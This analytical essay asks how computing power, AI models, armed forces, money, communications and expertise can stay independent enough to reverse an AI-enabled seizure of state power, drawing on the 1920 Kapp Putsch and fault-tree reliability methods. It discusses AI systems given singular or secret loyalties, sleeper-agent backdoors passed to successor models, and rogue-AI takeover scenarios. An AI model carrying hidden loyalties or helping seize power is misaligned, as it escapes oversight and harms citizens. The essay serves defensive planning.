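# Which Assets Must Stay Distributed to Keep an AI-Enabled Power Grab Reversible

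## What reversing a power grab requires

An AI-enabled power grab is a seizure of control over a state by one person or a small group, made possible by AI that replaces the people they would otherwise have needed. A general who wants to seize the capital has always needed soldiers willing to march on it, and a president who wants to rule without a parliament has needed officials willing to carry out decrees that many of them think illegal. If AI can do the work of these soldiers and officials, far fewer people get the chance to refuse.

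The *controller* is the person or group that has seized power, or is in a position to do so. A *reversal* is the return of power to lawful, accountable institutions after a seizure, so a coup that replaces one general with another is not a reversal. Whether a reversal is possible depends on what people other than the controller still hold. Six kinds of asset matter most: computing power, AI models, armed forces, money, communications and human expertise. Each is useful for a reversal only in the hands of an *independent holder*, meaning a person or body that can use it without the controller's permission, staff, software, power supply or payments. A regional government with its own data centre is not an independent holder if the controller can switch off the electricity.

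A power grab has three phases, which can overlap. *Seizure* is taking control. *Consolidation* is removing those who could still resist. *Entrenchment* is making the control permanent.

Reversal gets harder with each phase. During seizure, most of the means of resistance are still in place, and the controller has to win over or neutralise many people quickly. Many of them are waiting to see who will win, so an early and visible failure can turn them against the controller. During consolidation, the controller removes obstacles one at a time by dismissing judges, replacing commanders, closing newspapers and taking over accounts. Each removal leaves one fewer holder of the means of resistance and makes refusal more dangerous for the rest, because fewer people are left to refuse alongside them. Once control is entrenched, opponents must rebuild the means of resistance before they can use them,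 while the regime watches them.

Even entrenched regimes have had weak points. Rulers age, lieutenants quarrel, and the army sometimes refuses to shoot. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives reasons to think AI could remove these weaknesses. A ruler could replace even the closest allies with loyal AI systems, and could leave those systems pursuing the same goals far into the future. If the country also led the world in AI, its new rulers might come to dominate other states, leaving nobody outside able to help reverse the power grab.

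### Why rulers have needed other people

Power is already very unevenly spread. Almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*. But according to the same profile, the concentration is far from total: more than two billion people live in electoral democracies, the largest national economy makes up no more than a quarter of world GDP, and no company's share reaches 1%.

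Constitutions, elections and competition law explain part of that spread, but they rest on a restraint that nobody designed. As Forethought puts it, even dictators rely on others to stay in power, since force takes soldiers, government takes civil servants and wealth takes a workforce. These people have a practical veto even without a formal one, because the work stops if enough of them stop doing it. A constitution that divides power depends on this practical veto more than its text suggests, since a court's ruling against a president binds only if officials and soldiers treat it as binding.

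Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways advanced AI would remove the need for these people. By advanced AI, they mean systems that are better than top human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, public administration, persuasion and cyber offence, and that can run robots to replace soldiers and manual workers. They wrote in April 2025 that such systems were far beyond those that existed then.

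*Singular loyalty* is an AI system's obedience to one person or small group above the law and all others. It probably won't arise by default, because AI in an army or a ministry will face a lot of scrutiny, but it could still come about without anyone plotting at the start. In one scenario, tension with a rival power leads a military to buy AI-controlled robots in a hurry. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, wants the robots to obey his orders. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. The robots will then carry out some illegal orders. In another scenario, a popular president fills the executive branch with systems that put presidential directives first and run only minimal legal checks. Officials resign in protest, but the president continues and the courts let the automation proceed. The alternative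 is *law-following AI*, which is built to refuse unlawful orders from anyone. Leaders have everyday reasons to prefer AI that obeys them instead, long before any of them thinks about a coup.

A *secret loyalty* is a singular loyalty hidden from those who test and use the system. According to Forethought, the most likely source is the head of an AI company who has already replaced senior engineers with obedient AI. That person would tell the AI workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal, and no other human would need to know. Those models would help design their successors and pass the loyalty on, until some descendant runs military equipment. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until a trigger appears, so the basic idea has been demonstrated. It is much less clear how well a hidden loyalty would survive several generations of training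 and outside testing. Forethought claims only that detection could be very difficult, especially when the company is technically well ahead of the bodies checking its work.

*Exclusive access* means that only a few people can use AI much more capable than anyone else's. Plotters who have it need no foothold in the army or the ministries. They could have AI design and build weapons without human staff who might blow the whistle, or hack autonomous weapons the state already fields. They could also use it for ordinary political work, such as producing propaganda and looking for holes in constitutional safeguards. Forethought estimates that by 2030 one project could run 1 to 10 billion copies, if AI systems come to need no more computation than a human brain for the same work. Each copy would work about five times a person's hours, so together they would be equivalent to 5 to 50 billion human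 workers. The estimate depends mostly on that assumption about computation, but even a thousandth of it would be 5 to 50 million workers.

Exclusive access also strengthens the other two mechanisms, since people with much better AI can hide loyalties that nobody else has the tools to find. It also widens the gap in capability between whoever seizes power and anyone who might try to reverse the seizure.

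Most of Forethought's recommendations are preventive, such as rules against helping with coups, audits for hidden loyalties, and using several suppliers for military AI. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards while gaining power. The remaining option would then be to reverse the power grab, and the evidence on how reversal works comes from past cases in which humans did all the jobs.

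### The Kapp Putsch, March 1920

Germany's Weimar Republic was little more than a year old when part of its army turned on it. The Treaty of Versailles required the government to cut the army to 100,000 men and disband the Freikorps, volunteer paramilitary units left over from the war. On 29 February 1920 the defence minister, Gustav Noske, ordered the dissolution of one of them, the Ehrhardt naval brigade, which had about 5,000 soldiers according to German History in Documents and Images, an online archive. General Walther von Lüttwitz, who commanded the regular troops around Berlin, defied the order and demanded new elections and the supreme command for himself. When he did not get them, he sent the brigade towards the capital on the evening of 12 March. His civilian partner was Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing official from East Prussia.

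That night Noske asked his generals to fight. According to *Arnold Brecht on the Kapp Putsch in 1920* (1966), an excerpt from the memoirs of a senior Chancellery official, all but one advised against it, and Hans von Seeckt explained that the German army does not shoot at the German army. (Other accounts give two dissenters.) President Friedrich Ebert and most of the cabinet left for Dresden. The brigade marched in soon after six on Saturday morning, which gave the putsch a military victory, and Kapp declared himself chancellor.

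The new regime had trouble governing. In the half hour before the rebels reached the Chancellery, Brecht collected the metal stamps that made government decrees look official. When a man with two armed soldiers asked whether he would work for Chancellor Kapp, he answered that he knew only Chancellor Bauer, put on the overcoat with the stamps in its pockets and walked out. Kapp's daughter arrived to draft the regime's manifesto but found no typist or typewriter, so the text missed the Sunday papers, according to *Gene Sharp's account of Kapp Putsch, Germany (1920)*. Kapp had promised a cabinet of experts, but qualified people turned him down, and some posts stayed empty to the end.

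Money was harder still to get. Kapp's troops occupied the city, but the Reichsbank, the central bank, refused his request for ten million marks. In Sharp's account, it refused because the request lacked an authorised signature: every undersecretary in the ministries had declined to sign, and the cashier treated Kapp's own signature as worthless. The regime then ordered its representatives to take the money by force if necessary. According to the Global Nonviolent Action Database, a collection of case histories of civil resistance, the representatives refused to be "official bank robbers".

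Meanwhile a general strike shut down the country, though accounts differ by a day or so on when it began. Brecht says the government's press chief handed him a written call for it before seven on Saturday, while the database dates Ebert's appeal to Sunday 14 March. Feldman (2008), in *Big Business and the Kapp Putsch*, says the trade unions called the strike on the 14th, and other historians say it started on the 15th. These dates are roughly compatible, since some Berlin factories had closed by Saturday noon, the unions took over the leadership on Sunday, and by Monday Berlin had no trams, gas or electricity and its water supply was failing. Estimates of the number of strikers run as high as 12 million. On Monday Kapp's government decreed the death penalty for ringleaders and pickets, but the strike kept spreading until it stopped nearly all rail traffic.

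The army never fought a battle over the putsch. Commands in the east accepted Kapp, the garrison in Stuttgart stayed loyal to Ebert, and many units waited. Each day without money or trains made the plotters look more likely to lose. On Tuesday 16 March Britain let it be known that it would not recognise the new government, and that night a battalion in Berlin mutinied and arrested its officers. On Wednesday the Berlin security police, who had gone along with the putsch, demanded Kapp's resignation. He resigned that afternoon, less than five days after the brigade had set out. By then, street clashes had killed or wounded more than a hundred people.

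Historians explain the putsch's failure differently. Schneider (2021), in *Der Generalstreik gegen den Kapp-Lüttwitz-Putsch im März 1920*, writes that the unions saved democracy with the strike. Feldman puts the bureaucracy's refusal next to the strike, and adds that the conspirators had too narrow a base and disagreed about what they wanted. Brecht gives equal weight to the workers, the loyal state secretaries and the shallowness of the plot. He was a state official himself and may be a little too generous to his colleagues, since much of the senior bureaucracy sympathized with Kapp but avoided taking sides, and in the eastern provinces it supported him. We can't know what would have happened without the strike or without the cashier, but in all three accounts the plotters failed because they didn't have enough people.

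The 1920 putsch doesn't support a broader conclusion, because Kapp never consolidated power. He did not capture the president, purge the ministries, break the unions or put his own men in charge of the Reichsbank. Despite Monday's decree, he and Lüttwitz were unwilling to use the army against Berliners, and by then most of their troops had lost faith in them anyway. The case therefore doesn't show whether the same strike would have lasted through a month of executions and hunger.

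It was also unusually clear to the officials who held legitimate authority, because the constitutional president was alive, free and telling them to disobey. Brecht contrasts this with 1932 and 1933, when the president had appointed the new chancellors and loyalty to the constitution no longer clearly required officials to oppose them. A power grab by a sitting head of government would look more like those years than like 1920.

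If Kapp had had the AI that Forethought describes, his manifesto would have made the Sunday papers. An automated payments system would have paid whoever held the credentials, without needing a cashier's approval. Kapp did have a strike-breaking force, the Technical Emergency Corps, but crowds fought it in the streets. AI and robots able to run the power stations would have made the strike much less effective. If the security police had been machines trained to obey him, they could not have changed their minds on Wednesday.

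### The four tasks of a reversal

The people who undid the putsch had to do four different things. A later reversal would have to do them too, under worse conditions.

They had to *learn what had happened*. When the cabinet reached Stuttgart, its most urgent problem, by Brecht's account, was to find out which units were loyal, which had gone over and which were wavering. On the way there, they had dropped a plan to telegraph ahead for a military reception because they could not be sure that the garrison would not arrest them. In Berlin the plotters stopped the newspapers and took over the telegraph, so editors posted the news in the windows of some fifty press agencies. Soldiers at the Brandenburg Gate made this seizure obvious, but a secret loyalty or a slow takeover by a lawful president might give people no such clear sign.

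They had to coordinate, because a worker who strikes alone loses a job and a cashier who refuses alone may be shot. Both need some reason to think that others will do the same. The strike call gave them one, and it worked because the unions already existed and could reach their members without newspapers. They could also agree on exemptions for hospitals, waterworks and the workers' sickness funds. Unusually, religious and liberal unions joined the socialist ones. People believed the call even though there was little proof that it was genuine, since the ministers' names at the bottom were in the press chief's handwriting. They might be more careful in a world where anyone can fake a minister's voice.

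They had to *deny or overcome force*. In 1920 denial was enough. Ebert's side had no units willing to attack the brigade, but Ebert's side won because the brigade could not run a country and the troops around it gradually withdrew their support. On the first night soldiers refused to defend the republic, and by Tuesday some were refusing to serve the putsch. A divided army therefore stops a controller from using all of the state's force, but it can also stop the lawful government from using any.

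They also had to *govern afterwards*, and this went worst. The government was back in office, but much of the threat remained. The unions kept the strike going until 22 March to press their own demands. Weimarer Republik's *The Weimar Republic* recounts that workers in the Ruhr had formed a "Red Army", and that the government sent Freikorps and regular troops, whose loyalty had just proved doubtful, to put it down. The fighting lasted weeks and killed more than a thousand of the rebels. Noske lost his ministry, and Seeckt, who had declined to defend the government, became head of the army. Traugott von Jagow was the only leading plotter who ever stood trial, and veterans of the Ehrhardt brigade went on to found a secret society that carried out assassinations.

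The six assets serve these tasks unequally.

| Asset | Tasks it serves most | What it does in a reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Communications | Learning, coordinating | Carries news and calls to act that people can recognise as genuine |
| Money | Coordinating, governing | Supports those who refuse to work for the controller, then pays the restored state's staff |
| Armed forces | Denying or overcoming force | Refuse the controller's orders, protect lawful institutions |
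| Human expertise | Denying force, governing | Withholds skilled work from the controller, keeps essential services running for everyone else |
| AI models | Learning, overcoming force, governing | Detect tampering and forgery, defend networks, do work for which people are too few |
| Computing power | The same as AI models | Runs the models, which are inert files without it |

The last two rows have no counterpart in 1920. They matter because if the controller has exclusive access to strong AI, the people trying to learn, coordinate and defend themselves face planning and hacking they cannot match. How much AI they would need is disputed, and some people think no realistic amount would be enough if the controller had a large lead.

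### How likely such seizures are

All this preparation takes effort and resources, so it matters whether the danger is real. *Paths to extreme power concentration*, posted in Forethought's newsletter on 26 November by the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026), estimates a roughly 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future.

The figure assumes that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives this century and that someone solves the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. For a reader who thinks there is an even chance that both happen, this estimate contributes only about 11 or 12 percentage points of risk, and the reader would still need to add the risk from worlds where either assumption fails. nonplus acknowledges that the ranges are wide and that they mix gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs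 are more detailed gut estimates.

The 23% also refers to a different event from an AI-enabled power grab. In one of the post's two largest routes to that event, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, and its rulers do not need to seize a state they already control. A clique could also take over one country without coming near control of the world's future. That would be a power grab, but it would not count towards the 23%. The number therefore cannot be used as the probability that a particular government falls.

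The breakdown is probably more useful than the total. Most of the risk involves a head of government, and the other leading route is a democratic head of government teaming up with a top AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader come to about 8%, mainly because the company's own government could notice a firm growing too powerful and stop it. If this breakdown is right, the typical controller would begin with lawful command of the army, the treasury and the police, so Brecht's question of which chancellor is the real one would no longer be easy to answer.

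Steckler (2026), a former US Army company commander, argues in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* that such scenarios underrate physical obstacles. He is writing about rogue AI, meaning systems that act against everyone's wishes, and considers three ways they could get hard power: taking over the existing arsenal, building their own, or persuading the military to stand down. He sees several obstacles to each. The United States has over two million troops and about 750 bases abroad, and most of its equipment is physically guarded, crewed by people and disconnected from the internet. Steckler was once responsible for some $400 million worth of helicopters, drones and other equipment, and he writes that a swarm of AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with full control of the internet and the power grid. Today's military drones mostly have human pilots and need people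 to launch them. Armies also change slowly. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about thirty years after the machine gun had made them obsolete, and the nuclear command system used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019. No single obstacle is decisive, he says, but a takeover would have to overcome them all while the world grew more alert.

Much of this applies to human plotters as well. Like a rogue system, a company chief with highly capable AI cannot hack a helicopter that has no network connection, and would need factories and time to build a private arsenal. Slow military procurement also limits how soon singular loyalty could matter in the armed forces, because the army would first have to buy the robots.

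Other parts of Steckler's argument do not carry over to human plotters. Steckler can fairly ask why an AI would want to seize power, and why humans would be careless enough to give it the means. It is obvious why a person might want power, and a head of government can order the automation of the army openly, with a budget and a legal basis. A rogue AI is unlikely to persuade soldiers to stand down, whereas a commander-in-chief can order them to. Human plotters can also bring human followers, and they do not have to defeat the whole army, because even two million troops are an obstacle only to the extent that some of them would act against the coup. Forethought notes that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out. The Ehrhardt brigade took Berlin with about 5,000 men, and the size of the German army made no difference because it would not fire on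 fellow troops.

The time scales also differ. A thirty-year lag in retiring the cavalry is reassuring about the next few years but much less so about a century, the period nonplus considers. Steckler's case depends on equipment staying crewed, guarded and offline, and governments can gradually reverse that choice through what they buy.

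## How to tell whether an asset is really distributed

An analyst can test whether an asset is really distributed by choosing a particular controller, working out what that controller would have to capture to deny the asset to everyone else, and then estimating how long the remaining holders could keep using it. This works better than counting holders, which can be very misleading. For example, ten ministries may have ten computer systems but still all depend on one company because their staff log in through it. Most of this method comes from reliability engineering, which tries to predict how rockets and power stations will fail.

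In a hypothetical country, five regional governments, A to E, each own a data centre. If someone seized the national government, opponents of the takeover would need at least one of the five data centres to run AI for the courts, hospitals and regional police.

### Controllers and holders

A holder can be independent of one controller but dependent on another, so the analysis has to begin by naming the likely controllers. In most countries these are the head of government, the leader of an AI company, a military commander and a foreign state. Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* discusses similar actors, namely heads of state, company leaders and rival countries.

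The actors who might attempt a power grab have different means of control. A head of government can issue decrees, replace officials, stop budgets and send the police. The leader of an AI company can withdraw or alter the models that others rely on, and may also run the cloud service that hosts them. A military commander can occupy a building but has no easy way to change a software contract. A foreign state usually can't send police, but it can order companies under its jurisdiction to cut off supplies.

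Pairs of people also matter, because an asset that is safe from a head of government and from an AI company's leader when each acts alone may not be safe from the two acting together.

The list of holders should contain whoever could operate the asset tomorrow, often someone other than the owner. If region B owns its building but a contractor has the passwords and employs all the engineers, the contractor belongs on the list.

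### Six tests of independence

Each holder then faces the same six questions, once for each controller.

| Test | Question | How a regional data centre could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Can the controller lawfully order the holder to hand over the asset or stop using it? | An emergency decree puts it under a national ministry |
| Location | Can the controller's police or soldiers reach it quickly? | It stands in the national capital |
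| Ownership | Can the controller buy it, nationalise it or appoint its managers? | A national agency holds most of the shares |
| Technology | Can the controller switch it off or alter it from a distance? | Its software stops unless a vendor renews the licence |
| Staff | Can the controller dismiss, arrest or call away the people who run it? | Its only engineers work for a national contractor |
| Supplies | Does it need the controller's electricity, parts, updates or money? | One national utility provides its power |

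The European Union already uses similar tests. The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance* describes how the Commission judged bids to supply cloud services to EU institutions. The Commission graded each bidder from 0 to 4 on eight objectives, which cover all six tests plus security compliance and environmental sustainability.

Two rules in the Commission's assessment are worth copying. First, a bidder's overall level is its lowest level on any objective, because strength in seven areas doesn't protect a service that someone can shut down through the eighth. The Commission also calculates a weighted score, but only to compare bidders that have reached the minimum level. Second, the assessment covers subcontractors and suppliers, repeating 19 of its 43 questions for every technical layer of the service. One criterion is whether a service could keep running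 securely if its vendor withdrew support.

The Commission concedes that the top level, with no critical dependence on anyone outside the EU, is out of reach for now because of chips and other hardware. The same would be true almost anywhere. According to Stead and Hobbs, Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced semiconductors. A test that every holder fails doesn't help anyone choose between them, so it is more useful to ask what a supplier could do to equipment it has already delivered. Installed chips keep running if the chipmaker stops deliveries, but they might stop the same day if a software vendor revokes a licence.

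The bigger problem with borrowing the framework is that it measures only control from outside the EU. A wholly European cloud company could score very well even if the head of government of the country where it keeps its servers could send in the police. A region might be safer with a foreign supplier if it fears its own national government, but should want a domestic one if it fears a foreign power. Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services* reports a plan to make member states carry out such assessments for critical public services. If the plan passes, governments will have collected much of the information they need, but someone will have to review it again for the risk of domestic control.

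No holder is likely to be independent of every actor that might try to control it, but a planner can choose holders with different weaknesses so that no single actor can control them all.

### Finding the minimal cut sets

The six tests produce a list of weaknesses, and the next step is to find which combinations of them would cause failure. Engineers do this with a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to its causes. The standard advice is to take very small steps. When no water comes out of a tap, either the tap is blocked or no water is reaching it, and that should be settled before considering the water company. In the data-centre example, the failure is "no region can run the AI". That requires all five data centres to be out of action, and each can be out because soldiers hold the building, the staff have gone, the power is off or the software has stopped. The tree is complete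 when every branch ends in something a controller could do.

NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) defines a minimal cut set as a set of basic events that together cause the failure, but would not if any one were removed. For a power grab, the events are captures, so a minimal cut set is a group of holders or suppliers just large enough that capturing all of them denies the asset to everyone else.

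Suppose regions A, B and C buy electricity from the national utility and have no backup, while D and E have their own generators. All five run the same management software, which needs a licence from one vendor. There are then three minimal cut sets:

- the software vendor
- the utility, region D and region E
- all five regions

A controller needs only one of these and will probably pick the vendor. The five owners, five buildings and five sets of staff then provide no protection. If the regions switch to software that needs no licence, the smallest cut set grows from one member to three.

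The same tree, read the other way round, gives the smallest sets of things that are enough for the asset to survive, which engineers call path sets or success sets. Here, protecting the vendor and region D would be enough, which is useful to a defender with a small budget.

This analysis depends on a precise definition of success. In one of the handbook's examples, a cooling system succeeds if two of its three pumps start and run for 12 hours, which specifies both a number and a duration. If the opponents need two regions instead of one, the utility plus either D or E becomes a cut set, and so does any group of four regions. Even with the vendor excluded, the smallest cut set now has only two members.

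Cut sets with a single member are common in organisations that look dispersed. A country may have a dozen security agencies with separate budgets, headquarters and traditions, but if one official can dismiss all twelve heads, that official is a cut set. In business, price often creates such cut sets by drawing customers to the same supplier. Uptime Institute's *AWS outage* (2025) notes that the Northern Virginia region of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, is its oldest, most used and usually cheapest, so a disproportionate share of customers' work ends up there. When the region failed for nearly 15 hours in October 2025, it disrupted thousands of customers. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Cloud Outage Exposes Corporate Risk of Vendor Dependency* (2025) names a stockbroker, a business software company and a video game maker among them. These firms had different owners and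 no obvious connection, but they all relied on the same AWS region.

### Common-cause failure

A *common-cause failure* is one event that disables several holders at once. Stamatelatos and colleagues use the term a little more narrowly. They include known shared dependencies, such as a power supply, in the fault tree and reserve "common cause" for shared weaknesses that the tree doesn't show, such as a manufacturing flaw that inspectors missed. The distinction is useful because known suppliers belong in the cut sets, while unknown ones need an additional allowance.

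The Amazon outage began with a hidden weakness. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, three copies of a program, at three separate sites, kept the address records for a database that many other services used. The company had separated them so that the system would survive the loss of a site. One copy ran unusually slowly and overwrote the current list of addresses with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old list during cleanup, which left the database with no address. None of the three could repair the damage, so engineers had to do it by hand. Separate locations gave no protection because all three copies had the same defect and worked on the same record.

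The handbook shows how much such defects matter with the example of a system that fails only if all three of its parts fail. Each part has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three is one in a billion. If 1% of failures come from a cause that disables all three parts, the chance rises to about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times higher.

Suppose someone attempting a power grab has a 40% chance of capturing each of an asset's five holders, independently, and the asset remains useful as long as one holder survives. The chance of losing all five is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. If there is also a 20% chance of a single event that takes out all five, such as a decree or the loss of a shared supplier, the total rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4⁵, or about 21%.

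Doubling the number of holders hardly helps. With ten, the independent part almost vanishes and the 20% remains.

| Arrangement | Chance of failure if one holder must survive | Chance of failure if two must survive |
|---|---|---|
| Five holders, no shared event | 1% | 9% |
| Ten holders, no shared event | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Five holders, 20% shared event | 21% | 27% |
| Ten holders, 20% shared event | 20% | 20% |

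Removing a shared dependency, even partly, can therefore be worth far more than adding holders. If two of the five holders move to a different supplier and the other three stay, the chance of losing everything falls from 21% to about 4%, because the controller must now capture the two groups separately. Switching suppliers may well be cheaper than building five more data centres.

Adding holders sometimes helps more than eliminating the shared event. If the shared event has only a 2% chance and two holders must survive, five holders fail about 11% of the time. Eliminating the shared event brings that down to 9%, while adding five more holders brings it down to 2%. The better choice depends on the size of the shared risk, so it is important to search carefully for shared causes of failure. Components likely to fail together usually resemble one another in mission, manufacturer, maintenance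 or environment, according to a report from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator. For the five regions, the equivalents would include a common maintenance contractor, a common payroll system and a law that treats all of them alike.

The arithmetic is different when an asset's protection depends on people refusing, as it did with the undersecretaries' signatures in 1920. If five officials can each authorise a payment and each has a 40% chance of giving in, the chance that at least one signs is 92%, and adding more such officials raises it. Requiring three of the five to sign cuts the chance of authorisation to about 32%. The same kind of calculation applies to military commanders whose units a controller needs. Secrets are like payments that any one official can authorise, since one disloyal keeper is enough to betray a list of dissidents.

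### Holding time

A holder that survives the first day may still fail in the second week. *Holding time* is how long an asset stays usable after the controller cuts off supplies, updates and pay, and it is limited by whichever runs out first. Suppose region D has diesel for four days, a software licence that must be renewed every thirty days, wages for two months and spare parts for a year. Its holding time is four days, which is shorter than the Kapp Putsch, which lasted almost five. More money for wages would not extend it, but a bigger fuel tank could, up to the thirty days when the licence expires.

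The cut sets also change over time. If the licences have just been renewed, capturing the vendor has no effect for the first thirty days, but after that it is enough on its own. Once D and E have burned their diesel, the utility and a shared fuel supplier form a cut set, so the controller no longer has to capture either region. It makes sense to list the cut sets for several periods, perhaps a week, three months and two years, because a quick reversal and a slow one depend on different suppliers.

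Some of these time limits are hard to see. During the Amazon outage, machines that were already running kept running. But customers could start or change anything on a physical server only while it held an internal lease, which had to be renewed every few minutes, and over the next few hours the leases ran out. In some data warehouses, credentials expired and automatic software tried to replace the underlying machines, but no replacements were available. AWS restored the last of these warehouses more than 25 hours after it had repaired the database records. For a while, customers of the same warehouse service in every region of the world also couldn't run queries with their central login, because a defect sent part of the check to Virginia. Customers with local accounts still could. An emergency system that depends on a distant login server has the same weakness, and its owners may not find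 out until they need the system.

Holding time is harder to estimate for updates than for fuel. At level 2 of the European Commission's scale, a service keeps working after a break with its technology supplier but gets no more security patches. It might then withstand an ordinary criminal for months, but its holding time against a controller with much better AI for finding software flaws could be very short, and nobody can give a firm figure for it.

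A hostile supplier may also prefer to keep supplying and use the supply to do harm. During the outage, Amazon's support centre moved to a backup region as planned. Its designers had arranged for it to bypass the account system if that system failed to respond, but the account system returned wrong answers instead, and the support centre locked out legitimate customers. A controller who owns the vendor could cause a similar failure on purpose by sending a corrupted update or revoking selected users. Holders should know how long they can last without updates and whether they can refuse one.

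### Guesses, adversaries and unwilling holders

The 40% and 20% in the example are invented, and real estimates would not be much better, because no one has data on past AI-enabled power grabs from which to calculate the chance that a controller captures a data centre. NASA had trouble with such estimates even for hardware. Early in the Apollo programme, a calculation gave an unacceptably low chance of getting astronauts to the Moon and back, which discouraged the agency from using quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

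An analyst should vary the guessed probabilities to see which ones matter. With five holders and a 20% chance of a shared event, raising each holder's individual risk from 20% to 60% raises the total risk only from 20% to 26%. Raising the chance of the shared event from 5% to 40% raises the total from 6% to 41%, so an analyst with extra time should use it to study the shared event. The cut sets require no probabilities and are probably the method's most reliable output.

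Engineers also assume that parts fail by accident, whereas a capable controller will look for the weakest point in the system. Averaging over all possible attacks therefore understates the risk, and it is better to assess the cut set that this particular controller could capture most easily. Each capture can also make later ones easier, since the controller gains staff, money and information, and the remaining holders lose heart. Suppose the first capture has a 40% chance of success, and each success raises the chance of the next by 10 percentage points. The chance of losing all five holders is then nearly 7%, compared with 1% if the captures were independent and each had a 40% chance, even if no single event compromises several holders at once.

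Finally, holders must be willing to use what they have. If each of the five has a 60% chance of still being free, but a free holder acts only half the time, the chance that nobody acts is about 17%, even if no single event affects them all. But their fears would be linked, because they would all read the same news about arrests.

More holders may even make each one less likely to act. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) argued that adding guards to nuclear sites can increase the risk they are meant to reduce. He gave three reasons: every new guard might be a traitor, guards slack off when they expect others to do the job, and people who feel protected take more chances. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan built a computer simulation of these ideas. Security improved at first as guards were added, then declined before reaching its target because the force had grown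 too large to vet properly. Slacking made this worse. Overconfidence alone did not cause a decline, but it left the system more exposed to traitors. The simulation starts from Sagan's assumptions, so it can't confirm them, and at least one critic thinks he overstated the dangers of redundancy.

Still, the worry about slacking also applies readily to five regional governments, each of which could reasonably wait for another to defy the capital first. One remedy is to decide in advance which holder must act on which event, and to give it the legal authority to do so. But a controller who learns of the arrangement will know whom to arrest first, so at least one other holder needs the same duty.

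## Computing power outside the controller's reach

If someone seized the capital, the five regions in the example would need their data centres for new jobs as well as the everyday work of courts, hospitals and police. The most urgent new job would probably be defending networks. A controller with strong AI can search a hospital's software for flaws, so the hospital needs its own AI to find and fix them first. Opponents would also have to compare thousands of orders, videos and messages to pick out the forgeries and work out what was happening. Ordinary services would have to continue too, and a region that has handed its payroll and benefit claims to AI may be unable to pay staff or claimants once its supplier closes the account.

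These jobs all need *inference*, which means running a model that someone has already trained. Training a new model is much harder. Opponents might want to train one if they suspected the existing models had secret loyalties, or if the controller's AI had pulled too far ahead of theirs.

### Running a model and training one

A model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, that are adjusted during training. To run it, an operator loads the whole list into the chips' memory. The chips then do about two operations per active parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, and it uses trillions of tokens.

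Training a model takes far more computing power than running it. Sixteen of Nvidia's H200 chips are enough to run Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025. The model has one trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for any one token, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. If each chip sustained 400 trillion operations a second, sixteen would need nearly 15 years to train it, while a thousand would need about three months.

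Even three months is too optimistic, because it covers only the final training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that most of the computing power OpenAI used for research and training in 2024 went to experiments rather than final runs. Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions of dollars. Adapting an existing model is far cheaper, and a small reserve of computing power could be enough to train it on a country's laws or forms. But nobody could be sure that this training would remove a hidden loyalty.

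### Who owns, hosts and makes the chips

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents, which compare each chip's peak speed with that of Nvidia's H100. Google alone holds about a quarter of the AI computing power sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, and three quarters of Google's share comes from chips it designed itself.

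The best-known AI developers rent most of their computing power. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. In December 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. These estimates have wide margins, and DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. The five together used about 6 million. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total at 17.1 million, which would leave nearly two thirds for all other uses, including the systems that choose what people see on Google and Meta.

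Divided ownership of computing power is a stronger check on some controllers than on others. The head of an AI company that rents its chips could lose access to them if their owner objected. A US president would face five owners with separate boards and shareholders, but all five are subject to American law, so one emergency order could cover them all.

The chips are just as concentrated geographically. Since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Some of the rest is in data centres that American companies own. Liu and Turobov's *AI supply chain country report* (2026) distinguishes between the country where a firm has its headquarters and the country where it operates, and notes that neither connection alone gives a government control. If an American company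 runs a data centre in Norway, the Norwegian police can enter the building, but staff in America may be able to lock every customer out of the computers inside.

TSMC and Nvidia dominate the making and design of AI chips, and nobody could quickly replace them. Huawei, the main Chinese maker, will produce less than 4% as much as Nvidia in 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Opponents of a seizure of power would therefore have to rely on chips bought beforehand.

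### How a controller could deny chips to others

Closing a cloud account is the fastest way to cut off a customer's computing power. It takes one order to the provider's staff, and it works against any customer that owns no chips, including OpenAI and Anthropic. An agency that runs all its AI in a rented account has a holding time of roughly zero against whoever controls the provider.

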